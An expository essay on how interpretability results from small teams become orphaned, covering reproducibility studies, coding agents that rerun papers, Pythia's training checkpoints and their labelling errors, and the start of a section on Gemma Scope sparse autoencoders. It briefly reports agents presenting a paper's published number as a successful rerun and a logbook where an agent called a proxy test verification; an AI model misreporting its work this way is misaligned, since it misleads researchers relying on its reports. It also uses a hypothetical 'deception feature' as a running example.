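# Shared interpretability infrastructure and the survival of small-team research results

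## How research results become orphaned, and what it takes to extend one

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers record the numbers a model computes while producing its answer, look for patterns in them, and alter some to see how the output changes. Small teams, such as two people on a fellowship or a doctoral student and an adviser with a short grant, do a good deal of this work. They publish a paper, upload some files and disband, and after a while the files stop being usable.

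Several shared resources exist at least partly to prevent that. Pythia is a suite of language models with copies saved throughout training. Gemma Scope is a large set of ready-made analysis tools that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma models. Neuronpedia is a public website where anyone can browse and test what researchers have found inside models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives people who lack the hardware remote access to large models, and file hosts such as Hugging Face store models and data. These resources succeed if a stranger can build on a finding after the original team has moved on.

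A published result is orphaned when nobody maintains it and outsiders can no longer rerun or build on it without rebuilding it. A result is extendable when outsiders can rerun it and then take it further with new inputs, methods or models. Age alone doesn't orphan a result. A ten-year-old finding with working downloads and clear instructions is easier to extend than a paper from last spring whose key file was stored on the first author's university drive.

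Results from small, short-lived teams are orphaned for mundane reasons. A fellowship ends, and the cloud account it paid for closes. A grant pays for a new finding but rarely for a year of answering bug reports about the old one. Authors change jobs. Large laboratories lose people too, but a colleague there can take over the repository, whereas a team of two may have nobody left to do so. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, a paper on checking machine-learning results, list three main reasons why a paper's code or data is unavailable: "the developer left", there was no time for polishing, or a company preferred not to disclose it. They don't accept the first as an excuse, and say that even an intern who will leave after a few months should tidy the code first. Their list is based on experience, not a survey, and reproducibility studies generally record which files are missing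 but seldom why. They also found that papers with public code collect more than twice as many citations on average, but this is only a correlation, and citations are a weak incentive for someone who has left research.

### The basic terms

When a language model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", the text passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The numbers the model computes at a given layer for a given input are its activations. The model's weights (or parameters) are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how each layer transforms what it receives, and they stay the same for every input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, which lets researchers examine its activations, whereas an ordinary chat window shows only text. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment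 in training.

Raw activations are hard to read because each number tends to be involved in many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the Eiffel Tower sentence, it might rewrite 2,000 numbers as a sum of 50 directions chosen from 16,000. Each learned direction is called a feature, and researchers identify it by its SAE and index number. One of the 50 might appear mostly in text about Paris. To test whether that feature affects the model's output, a researcher makes an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activations during a run. For example, the researcher might subtract the direction and see whether "Paris" becomes a less likely next word.

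### Five conditions, and one invented case

In a hypothetical case, two people on a fellowship report that feature 12,082 of a certain SAE tracks deception. The feature is active when the model gives a false answer to a question it answered correctly a moment before, and the model lies less when they weaken the feature. Two years later, a stranger wants to know whether the finding holds for other kinds of lies and for a newer model, but neither author answers email.

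Extending the finding requires the same model, the same artifacts (the files the study produced or depended on), code that runs, enough compute, and a record of what the authors did. Any one of these can be missing even when the other four are available.

To extend the result, a researcher first needs the same model. The paper names an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, but its developer has since released corrected files under the same name. An SAE fits the activations of the model it was trained on. Given activations from somewhat different weights, it will still return a value for feature 12,082, but nobody knows what that value means any more. The problem would be worse if the two fellows had trained their own copy of the model to lie more often and kept it in the account that closed. If they had used a hosted model, the host might have retired it. The NeurIPS checklist, reprinted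 in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), accepts access to a hosted model as "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility." That access may satisfy a reviewer at submission, but it doesn't help someone who tries to extend the work after the host has retired the model.

The SAE is the one artifact that can't be replaced. The number 12,082 identifies a feature only within that SAE, and there is no reason to expect the same feature at that position in a second SAE trained by the same recipe. Anyone extending the result also needs the prompts that made the model lie and the labels showing which answers counted as lies. New prompts are easy to write, but a negative result would then leave it unclear whether the finding was false or the new prompts elicited different behavior.

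Code fails for more mundane reasons. A library has renamed a function, the install list gives no version numbers, or a script points to a folder on an author's old laptop. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reruns interpretability studies and applied it to thirty of them, ten written by humans and twenty by other agents. In one human-written repository, a notebook would not open because its file lacked a closing brace. Another had no code for two sets of experiments reported in its paper. Over 90% of the thirty studies had at least one reproducibility failure. That figure should be discounted somewhat, because two thirds of the sample came from agents and a study failed a check if any one of three runs flagged it. But the two human-written repositories described here belong to papers from 2024 and 2025, so code can have these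 problems without years of neglect.

Compute is the only condition that can improve with time, because hardware tends to get cheaper. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. But extending the finding often means using a bigger model. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes just to load, and the fellowship's free cloud credits ended when the fellowship did.

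Extending a result also requires a record of how it was produced. That record should include how strong feature 12,082 must be to count as active, at which word it is measured, and which prompts the team threw out. It should also include whether the team examined a handful of features or all 16,000, because among 16,000 a few would separate lies from truths by luck. Authors seldom notice when such details are missing. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, observes that replication typically reveals underspecified details. For example, one of the agent-written studies that Bai and colleagues reran had reported a correlation of 0.66, but three reruns each gave 0.72. The code had used only the first twenty examples, and the report did not mention it. The difference was small and in the study's favour, but nobody could have found the cause from the report alone.

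### How often outsiders succeed

The machine-learning researcher Edward Raff spent years trying to rebuild published methods from their papers, without using the authors' code. He reports 162 successes in 255 attempts, or 64%, in *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that the rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped. That difference of about twenty points is perhaps the closest we have to an estimate of how much the success rate falls when researchers lose touch with the original authors. It is probably too high, because authors who reply to a stranger may also be the ones who wrote a clear paper.

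In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They did not contact the original authors, because they held that the documentation should contain everything necessary. They had to drop eight of the thirty papers, which needed data or hardware they could not get, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers that had shared both code and data, and five of the fifteen that had shared only data.

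The resulting rates are 86% and 33%. The direction of the difference is surely right, but its size is uncertain. By the standard Wilson formula, six out of seven is compatible with a true rate of about 49% to 97%, and five out of fifteen with 15% to 58%. "In part" is also a generous standard, since one matching experiment among many was enough to meet it. These were also famous papers, which presumably makes them easier than the average two-person project.

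Poor documentation, missing pieces of code and unclear versions hardly mattered to reproduction, as long as the authors had shared some readable code. Data problems mattered more. In five studies, the dataset named in the paper did not match the version online, and the team reproduced none of the five. A stranger can work out what messy code does by reading it, but can't recover the original data from a dataset that has changed without notice.

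Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. They found that the share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64% over the same decade, but they didn't rerun any experiments. Instead, they multiplied each year's sharing rates by Gundersen's rates of 86% and 33%, which are based on only 22 reruns. The trend in sharing is better supported, but it may have reversed. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked at five conferences, including three of the same ones, and found that the proportion of accepted papers with public code fell at every one in 2025. The proportion with model weights also fell, but less sharply.

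### What AI agents can repair

AI agents can now largely solve the problem of broken code, but that is only part of the trouble. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data without installation instructions. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported scores of 26.7% for GPT-5 and 33.3% for GPT-4.1. By June 2026, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had reported an agent that solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version. Better models explain only part of the improvement. GPT-5 itself reached 84.6% when Nadgir and colleagues ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and they had also fixed or removed a number of faulty tasks. Their small randomised trial on twenty papers is closer to the situation of someone outside the original team. People who worked with an agent finished in less than half the time,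 and a fifth of the sessions without one hit the three-hour limit.

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original replication files of 54 papers without first fixing defects such as missing packages and file paths that pointed to the original researchers' computers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repaired such defects in every case. It got 93.4% of 221 results right and reproduced 78.0% of the papers completely, compared with 62.1% and 35.8% for Codex.

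Both tests provided almost everything the agents needed. The CORE-Bench tasks come from packages that somebody had already verified as reproducible, and Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that they could reproduce by hand three times, apart from ten tasks with missing data or code. On those ten, both agents always correctly reported that reproduction was impossible. When the experimenters added a PDF of the original paper, Claude Code recognised this in only 63.3% of cases, probably because it took the expected number from the paper. Someone outside the original team who uses an agent to rerun an orphaned result should worry about the same problem. They would naturally provide the paper along with the files, and the agent might present the published number as the result of a successful rerun.

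In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a paper's materials are actually missing. They classified 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers by what their authors had released, then had four agents try to reproduce the central results of 100 of them.

| What the authors released | Share of the 687 papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 33% | 41% |
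| Code and data, no weights | 44% | 27% |
| Data, no code | 13% | 15% |

By this count, weights have become scarcer than code. The success rates probably understate what today's best systems can do, because Claude, GPT and Gemini agents were too expensive to test, each agent tried each paper only once, and no human attempted the same tasks for comparison. Chance could explain the drop between the first two rows, but not the drop to the last row. Of the 73 successes overall, 58 came from running a paper's own main script.

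Compute was hardly ever the obstacle, since the agents used less than a fifth of the GPU time available. But the benchmark excluded experiments that needed more than 96 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, so it can't show whether compute is an obstacle for very large models. Documentation was often poor. Salunkhe and colleagues could take the compute requirement directly from the paper in only 20 of the 100 cases. In 38 of the 400 runs, the agent measured the wrong released file, and stronger agents made this mistake no less often. For seven papers, the published model description or settings file contradicted the paper.

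Agents make the code condition much easier to meet. They also help somewhat with the record, since working code records what the authors did. Lost files remain a problem, and a worse one for interpretability than for machine learning in general. When a paper claims that a method reaches 79% accuracy, an agent that lacks the weights can train a new model and check whether it also reaches 79%. But a claim about feature 12,082 is about one particular file. An agent could train a new SAE on the same model and might well find a feature that responds to lies, but this would be a new finding with a new feature number, and someone else would have to maintain it.

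### Exists, loads, reproduces, worth extending

People often call a result "available" when they mean any of four things: the SAE file can still be downloaded; current software can load it and give it the right model's activations; the finding reproduces, so that feature 12,082, for example, separates lies from truths about as well as the paper reported; or the result is worth extending.

Studies in other fields suggest that much of the loss occurs because shared files exist but won't run. *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025) cites work on geoscience papers and on articles with computational notebooks in which the shared files often failed to run, but mostly gave the published results when they did. Agents are good at repairing this kind of damage, but working code doesn't always reproduce the published results. In *Computational Reproducibility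 of R Code Supplements on OSF* (2025), Chan, Schatto-Eckrodt and Gruber tested 30 papers, restoring the code by hand, and still found at least a fifth only partly reproducible. In 76 RECLAIM runs, agents carried out the right experiment faithfully but got a different number. Without a human rerun, Salunkhe and colleagues could not separate agents' errors from differences in hardware and random seeds.

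A public record of an attempt to reproduce a finding does not show that the finding reproduces. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, volunteers in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) used their coding agents to try to reproduce papers from ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and published logbooks for an automated judge to check. They examined 2,226 papers, according to a third-party summary of the results post, Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. About half had at least one verified claim, 266 reproduced in full, and independent teams disagreed about 242. Some logbooks record almost no testing of the paper's claims. In one from the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, the agent gave ten problems to a model over the internet, called this a proxy for the paper's experiment, and verified no claims.

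A successful rerun also doesn't show that a finding is right, because the same code on the same data will repeat the same mistake. Suppose that all of the fellows' deceptive prompts asked the model to play a character, and none of the honest ones did. Then feature 12,082 might track role-play instead of deception. If so, the paper's title would be wrong even if every file loaded and the numbers matched to the second decimal. The stranger would find this out only by testing lies without role-play and role-play without lies. Those tests require all five conditions, because the original study has to run before anyone can vary it.

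Someone must then decide whether that experiment deserves a week of a person's time, and so far agents seem poor at this. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a trial in which agents worked for six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. They read the literature, set up the machines and ran hundreds of experiments unaided, but they struggled to judge which hypothesis deserved the compute and when an approach had failed. The researchers who wrote the two papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, and the agents had to find their own direction, which may be harder than following up somebody else's claim.

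## Pythia: a model suite with its training history preserved

Developers of open-weight models usually publish only the final weights. Researchers can use these to study what the finished model computes, but not to find out when it acquired an ability or what data it was training on at the time. Some teams have trained their own models to answer such questions. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) notes that earlier studies of memorisation did this without releasing the models, so anyone who doubted the results first had to repeat the training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia suite so that everyone could study the same partly trained models.

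### What the suite contains

Pythia consists of sixteen models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size once on the Pile, a large collection of English text that includes web pages, scientific papers and computer code, and once on a deduplicated version of the Pile, with near-identical documents removed. The eight models for each version trained on the same text in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain a difference between the 410-million and the 12-billion-parameter model. EleutherAI also published the training code, the settings and a script that recreates the exact contents of every batch.

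Each model has 154 checkpoints: one from step 0, before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and 143 from every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each training step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 2,097,152 tokens in total, and then updates the model's weights. The model has therefore been trained on about 6.3 billion tokens by step 3,000 and 299,892,736,000 by the last step.

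The deduplicated Pile has about 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it reach the end shortly before step 99,000 and start again from the beginning. Researchers can compare checkpoints from before and after that point to study the effect of a second pass through the data. The full Pile has about 334 billion tokens, so the standard models finish training with roughly a tenth of it unused. A passage can therefore be in the Pile even though no standard Pythia model was trained on it, and Biderman and colleagues urge people to check with their script.

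At two bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of the 6.9-billion-parameter model takes 13.8 gigabytes of storage, and all 154 take about 2.1 terabytes.

| Size | GPU-hours for one training run | Storage for 154 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 510 | 0.02 TB |
| 160M | 1,030 | 0.05 TB |
| 410M | 2,540 | 0.13 TB |
| 1.0B | 4,830 | 0.3 TB |
| 1.4B | 7,120 | 0.4 TB |
| 2.8B | 14,240 | 0.9 TB |
| 6.9B | 33,500 | 2.1 TB |
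| 12B | 72,300 | 3.7 TB |

The sixteen models total about 15 terabytes, all on Hugging Face. Training them took far more computing time than a small team could afford. EleutherAI trained the whole suite, found inconsistencies and trained it again, using a total of 544,280 hours on A100 chips. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, provided the computing time.

### Questions that a finished model can't answer

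The simplest use of the checkpoints is to find out when a behavior appears during training. Biderman and colleagues tested the deduplicated models on arithmetic and trivia questions at various points in training, and counted how often the relevant numbers and names had occurred in the training data up to that point. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy began to correlate with those counts after about step 65,000. Smaller models hardly showed the pattern. With only the final weights, the team could have seen that the larger models do better on common facts, but not that this starts almost halfway through training.

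A known training order also lets researchers rerun part of the training with one change. In another experiment, Biderman and colleagues took models of four sizes back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training, then repeated the rest on the same text with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. On WinoBias, a test of whether a model links occupations to the stereotypical gender, all four made fewer stereotypical choices than the originals, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. If the team had compared models trained on two different collections of text, many other differences could have explained the result.

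Their third experiment is the most instructive here because outsiders later came to a different conclusion. Several of the authors expected a model to memorise more of what it read late in training. They gave the model the start of each training sequence, checked whether it continued it word for word, and found memorised sequences spread evenly throughout training. They concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation.

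Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, a group of five at Cambridge and ETH Zürich, asked a slightly different question of the same checkpoints. They wanted to know how much better a model predicts a text because it trained on that text. The direct way to find out is to train a second model without the text, which is much too expensive. Instead they borrowed a method from econometrics called difference-in-differences. It compares the texts in one batch with texts the model never saw:

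memorisation = (score of the batch after training on it − score before) − (change in the score of unseen texts over the same period)

The score is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts a text. Suppose the batch improves by 9 points between two checkpoints and the unseen texts improve by 6. Then 6 of the batch's 9 points come from the model getting better at predicting English in general, and the other 3 come from having read the batch. This works only if both groups would have improved equally without training on the batch, which is a reasonable assumption when the data is in random order.

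Lesci and colleagues found that memorisation is stronger and lasts longer in larger models, and that it depends considerably on where in the training order a text appears and on the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the weights is. The patterns were similar enough across sizes for small models to predict larger ones. Their finding on training order disagrees with the original paper's, probably because the two papers measured memorisation differently. Counting word-for-word copies catches only the extreme cases, many of which may be texts repeated many times in the Pile, while an average over whole batches picks up small effects. The five researchers were able to revisit and extend the original result with a better method and without training a model.

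Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues at Stanford then used the effect of training order to give developers a way to prove that somebody else's chatbot is a modified copy of their own model. Their test, described in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), takes a sample of the original training texts, measures the likelihood the suspect model assigns to each, and correlates those likelihoods with the texts' position in the training order. A copy should assign slightly higher likelihoods to later texts. An independent model's likelihoods have no connection with the order, and since the order was random, the developer can calculate the chance of a false alarm exactly.

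They tried this on more than forty fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models (OLMo is a later open suite from the non-profit institute Ai2). In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most about one in a hundred million. Pythia also provided an unusually good control, because its standard and deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter models have the same architecture and read largely the same text, but in unrelated orders. Only the deduplicated model's likelihoods correlated with the order of the deduplicated training data.

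Researchers were still using the suite in 2026. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) is about methods for guessing whether a text was in a model's training data. One of its experiments uses the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and texts from six sources in the Pile, with up to 1,000 texts per source from the training data and up to 1,000 from outside it. Such an experiment requires knowing what the model was trained on, which outsiders can't know for most models. The experiment also corrects for differences in vocabulary between the two groups, because a method could otherwise score well by detecting differences in topic.

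### PolyPythias: would another run have given the same result?

All of these studies share a weakness, which is that EleutherAI trained each model only once, from one random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and the shuffling of the text). A different seed would have produced a somewhat different model, so a researcher with one run per size can't tell whether a finding is true of language models in general or only of that run. Biderman and colleagues considered training with more seeds but decided against it because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million, or $400,000 per repetition of the suite.

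Two years later, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did it for the small models. They trained nine more seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. EleutherAI had added the two smallest sizes in November 2023, at the request of researchers who wanted to train sparse autoencoders on them. The 45 new runs brought each size to ten seeds, including the original, and added 6,930 checkpoints, 154 per run. Judging by the original GPU-hours, the 27 runs at the three larger sizes took about half as much computing as a single run of the 12-billion-parameter model. Stability AI again provided the computing.

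This was a successful test of whether Pythia can be extended. The team used the same version of the training code, settings and standard Pile as the original suite, so the new runs could be compared directly with the old ones. But Van der Wal, Schoelkopf and Biderman had all worked on the original suite, so this didn't test whether outsiders could do the same. Pietro Lesci, however, had come to Pythia as an outside user. On the GitHub issue page, where users report problems to EleutherAI, he asked how to identify the text that the deduplicated models were trained on twice, and later offered to add missing data on training loss.

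The broad results are mostly similar across the ten seeds. Accuracy on standard tests rises in much the same way, larger models do better, and much of the models' grammatical knowledge appears between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The team measured that knowledge by training small classifiers to read properties such as parts of speech from the models' activations, with similar results across seeds. A finding about when a kind of information becomes readable, or how it changes with model size, would probably have been the same with another seed.

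The seeds agree much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of each new model with those of the original, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was around 0.5 by the end of training. On a four-choice question, where two models that guess evenly would agree 25% of the time, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer about 62% of the time. So two models with nearly the same score often get different questions right. Even a correct explanation of why one Pythia model answers a particular question as it does may be wrong for the other nine.

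Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in training loss and scored well below the other eight. If EleutherAI had happened to use one of those seeds in 2023, people might have spent time explaining why 410-million-parameter models are oddly weak. Ten runs are too few to give a reliable failure rate (two in ten is compatible with anything from about 6% to 51%), and nobody has repeated the larger models enough to know how often this happens to them. The team also tried to predict a bad run from statistics of its weights. The signs appear before the scores drop, but a reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much computing.

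The results also bear on the pronoun experiment. Van der Wal and colleagues found that scores on tests of gender bias vary a lot between seeds, and they suspect that the tests are unreliable. Biderman and colleagues had used one of those tests, CrowS-Pairs, as one of their two measures, with only one run per model size. Their design gives some protection against seed variation, since the altered and unaltered models shared all their training up to the point where the pronouns changed. But I trust the clear shift on WinoBias more than the noisier improvement on CrowS-Pairs.

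### Errors in the released files

The Pythia models in use today replaced an earlier public version. In January 2023, EleutherAI renamed the whole suite and replaced one model that a typo had made smaller than intended. It had also trained some sizes with twice the batch size of the others, and had let the learning rate fall to zero for the two largest models but only to a tenth of its starting value for the rest. It therefore retrained every model with uniform settings and released the new ones under the existing names around the start of April 2023. The old ones moved to names ending in "v0".

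A script that loaded a Pythia model by name in March could therefore load different weights in April without any error message. The model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* reports no difference in benchmark performance between the two versions, so the change should matter little for benchmark studies, but someone with a sparse autoencoder trained on the old activations still needs the old weights. EleutherAI kept those weights available, and Hugging Face was still hosting EleutherAI's *pythia-12b-deduped-v0* in August 2026. For three of the v0 sizes, the checkpoint labelled step 1,000 actually comes from step 500, because EleutherAI changed the labels so that the same label means the same number of tokens in both versions.

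Users reported other faults. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests* lists missing checkpoints for the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models, a possible error in step 32,000 of the deduplicated 12-billion model, and identical checkpoints at steps 0 and 1 of every model. The identical checkpoints may be harmless, because the learning rate starts near zero and the first update might change nothing. EleutherAI has closed all of these reports, which suggests that someone dealt with them, though some may not have needed a fix.

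The most serious fault went unrecognised for longer. Lesci and colleagues left the 2.8-billion-parameter model out of their 2024 study because of a potential mismatch between its checkpoints and the data order. Much clearer evidence came in 2025, when Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the provenance test to pythia-2.8b-deduped and concluded that it was probably mislabelled. The model's likelihoods showed no relation to the deduplicated order (p = 0.91) but followed the standard order (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰). Its v0 version did match the deduplicated order.

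In *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an outside researcher then retrained the model from the published step 0 on each version of the Pile and measured which run ended up closer to EleutherAI's checkpoints. The standard Pile run was closer in every set-up. In the best one, its distance was 2.36, against 2.63 for the deduplicated Pile. The same test on the 70-million deduplicated model, which nobody suspected, favoured the deduplicated Pile, as expected. The researcher calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". Together with the provenance test, it leaves little doubt that these weights come from a run on the standard Pile, but it can't show whether EleutherAI trained on the wrong data or uploaded the wrong model.

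The researcher also found that the files for the standard 2.8-billion-parameter model were corrupt. In one format, all the checkpoints were the same and nearly identical to the final deduplicated model. In another, each checkpoint was a copy of the deduplicated one from the same step. Anyone who used these files to measure the effect of deduplication was comparing the deduplicated model with itself or a near copy. EleutherAI staff helped with the investigation and, according to the researcher, are repairing the corrupt files. They don't appear to have publicly confirmed the dataset mix-up.

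Published work relied on the label. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) compares five standard models with their deduplicated counterparts, including the 2.8-billion pair, and reports that deduplication makes the attacks less successful. The other four pairs can support that conclusion without the doubtful one. EleutherAI's experiment on word counts also used the deduplicated suite, so its counts for the 2.8-billion model may come from text that the model didn't read in that order. This probably has little effect on the result, since common words are common in both versions of the data and the 12-billion model showed the same pattern. For new work, the v0 deduplicated model looks like a good substitute. The 2.8-billion size already had the standard batch size and learning-rate schedule before the retraining, so the v0 model lacks little except the early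 checkpoints.

These errors were found because EleutherAI had published enough for others to check. If it had released only the final weights and a sentence about the training data, nobody could have run either test.

### What remains of the Pile

Both tests also depended on the training text, whose availability is less secure than that of the models. The Pile included Books3, a collection of pirated books. In the summer of 2023, the Rights Alliance, a Danish group that acts for copyright holders, had Books3 taken offline, and the original public download of the Pile disappeared as well. Other people have since shared versions without the disputed parts. These work for training a new model but can't reproduce Pythia's batches, because removing documents changes the contents of every later batch.

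For Pythia, the important copies of the Pile are the ones EleutherAI had already converted into tokens. The project's instructions, as copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms in March 2025, point to tokenised versions of the standard and deduplicated Pile on Hugging Face, already in the order the models read them. The instructions also include a checksum, a short code computed from the full file, that lets users confirm the deduplicated data hasn't changed. In July 2026, EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection still listed the equivalent ordering data for the extra seeds. That data had 153 downloads, while each of the smallest seed models had more than a thousand, so most users evidently download the models without the data.

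Tokens are numbered pieces of text that anyone with the tokeniser can turn back into words, so the tokenised copies preserve the training data almost completely and are open to the same copyright complaint. A study like that of Lesci and colleagues is possible as long as these copies stay online. If they were removed, researchers could still examine the weights at each checkpoint, but nobody could work out which text a model was trained on between two checkpoints.

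Some information about the training data is already harder to get. The pre-shuffled copies don't mark where one document ends and the next begins, and several users have asked EleutherAI for a deduplicated version that labels each document's source. Without those labels, someone who wants to know how medical papers affected a model can't tell which tokens came from them. Smaller labelled samples, such as the one used in the 2026 experiment on the 12-billion-parameter model, provide some of this information.

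### Are the models too old and too small?

When Pythia's models came out, they performed about as well as other open models of their size, but the field has advanced a long way since. They were trained on 300 billion tokens, and EleutherAI did not train them to follow instructions or reason step by step. In the arithmetic experiment, models below a billion parameters performed badly throughout training. Pythia is a poor choice for a team that wants to study deception, like the two fellows in the invented case, because the team needs a model that can answer questions reliably before it lies about them.

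Newer suites offer more capable models with a similar degree of openness. EleutherAI lists OLMo in its instructions among the projects that Pythia inspired. Ai2 released OLMo 3 in November 2025, along with its training data and intermediate checkpoints. Its models have 7 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on roughly twenty times as much text as Pythia. OLMo 3 is the better starting point for studying how a modern model acquires its abilities.

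OLMo doesn't replace Pythia for every purpose. Its two sizes are too few to show how something changes with scale, and even the smaller one is 17 times the size of a 410-million-parameter model that runs on a laptop. It also doesn't come in versions trained from ten different random seeds. For a small team, the cheapest plan is probably to develop a method on Pythia and then test it on OLMo, as Kuditipudi and colleagues did with earlier OLMo models. The test on OLMo is necessary because results from small models may not hold at that scale. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the learning curves of small models predict those of larger ones well, with correlations of 0.94 or more between sizes, but their largest model had 410 million parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model is almost eighty times bigger.

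### Pythia's record on the five conditions

Pythia lets later researchers study the same model as an earlier paper, provided that the paper says exactly which version it used. The model's name and training step are enough to identify the version for most of the suite, but the 2.8-billion-parameter models are a known exception. Most of the artifacts are still available, although the original text of the Pile is no longer at its original host and the tokenised copies could also be taken down.

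The code still runs, with some help. EleutherAI's instructions cover everything from downloading the data to converting the finished weights, and an outside contributor wrote the expanded version. But the researcher who retrained the 2.8-billion-parameter model found two sets of installation files with different software versions, and had to ask Stella Biderman which one EleutherAI had used. Even with the right one, the retrained weights never matched exactly. EleutherAI had used 64 chips and the researcher had at most 16, so the computer added the same numbers in a different order and rounded them differently. These differences grow during training. In the 70-million-parameter control, the weights were visibly different from the published ones after 1,000 steps. In practice, a lost checkpoint can't be recreated even with the code, data and settings, so the stored copies are much more valuable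 than the instructions for retraining.

Studying the checkpoints takes far less compute than training new ones. The 12-billion-parameter model needs 24 gigabytes of memory, and people without a machine with that much can turn to NDIF. Repeating the model's training would take 72,300 GPU-hours.

EleutherAI kept an unusually full record of what it did, including a public changelog, the settings for every model, and loss curves on a project page that its own instructions call "messy". But to resume training from the middle, as in the pronoun experiment, a researcher also needs the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the training program keeps alongside the weights. Because these files are large, EleutherAI offers only those from the final step for download and asks people who want the others to email Schoelkopf and Biderman. Schoelkopf had moved to Anthropic by the time PolyPythias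 came out.

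## Gemma Scope: sparse autoencoders released by Google DeepMind

Pythia's checkpoints preserve a model, but reproducing a finding about a particular feature, such as feature 12,082, also requires the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that the feature belongs to. Few small teams can train SAEs for a whole modern model. Until the summer of 2024, most SAE research used either small models or a single layer of a larger one, and some of the best-known SAEs were for private models that outsiders couldn't run. Google DeepMind responded by training SAEs for every layer of two open-weight Gemma 2 models and releasing them for free, as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe in *Gemma Scope* (2024).

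### How an SAE works

An SAE takes the n activations at one place in the model, x, and computes M numbers from them, one per feature, where M is much larger than n. It sets most of these to zero and rebuilds the original activations from the rest. Gemma Scope's SAEs do this in three steps:

z = W_enc x + b_enc

f_i = z_i if z_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder (W_enc and b_enc) gives every feature a provisional score. JumpReLU then removes any score that doesn't exceed its feature's threshold θ_i and leaves the others unchanged. The decoder multiplies the direction of each remaining feature i (column i of W_dec) by its score and adds up the results.

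Training adjusts the weights, biases and thresholds to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the number of active features, which researchers call L0.

Suppose x is (3, 5) and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the biases are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. The provisional scores are then 3, 5 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. If every threshold is 5.5, only the third feature is active. The reconstruction is 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64), with a squared error of 0.36. With different thresholds, the first two features could be active instead, and they would reconstruct (3, 5) exactly.

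The first solution has a loss of 0.36 + λ and the second has a loss of 2λ, so minimizing the loss yields the single feature when λ is above 0.36 and the pair when it is below. The same activations can therefore have two reasonable descriptions, and the researcher's choice of λ determines which one the SAE gives. This is why DeepMind trained several SAEs with different sparsity at each location.

Lieberum and colleagues evaluated each SAE by replacing the model's activations with its reconstructions of them and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. The model always became somewhat worse, but less so when the SAE had more active features.

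### What DeepMind released

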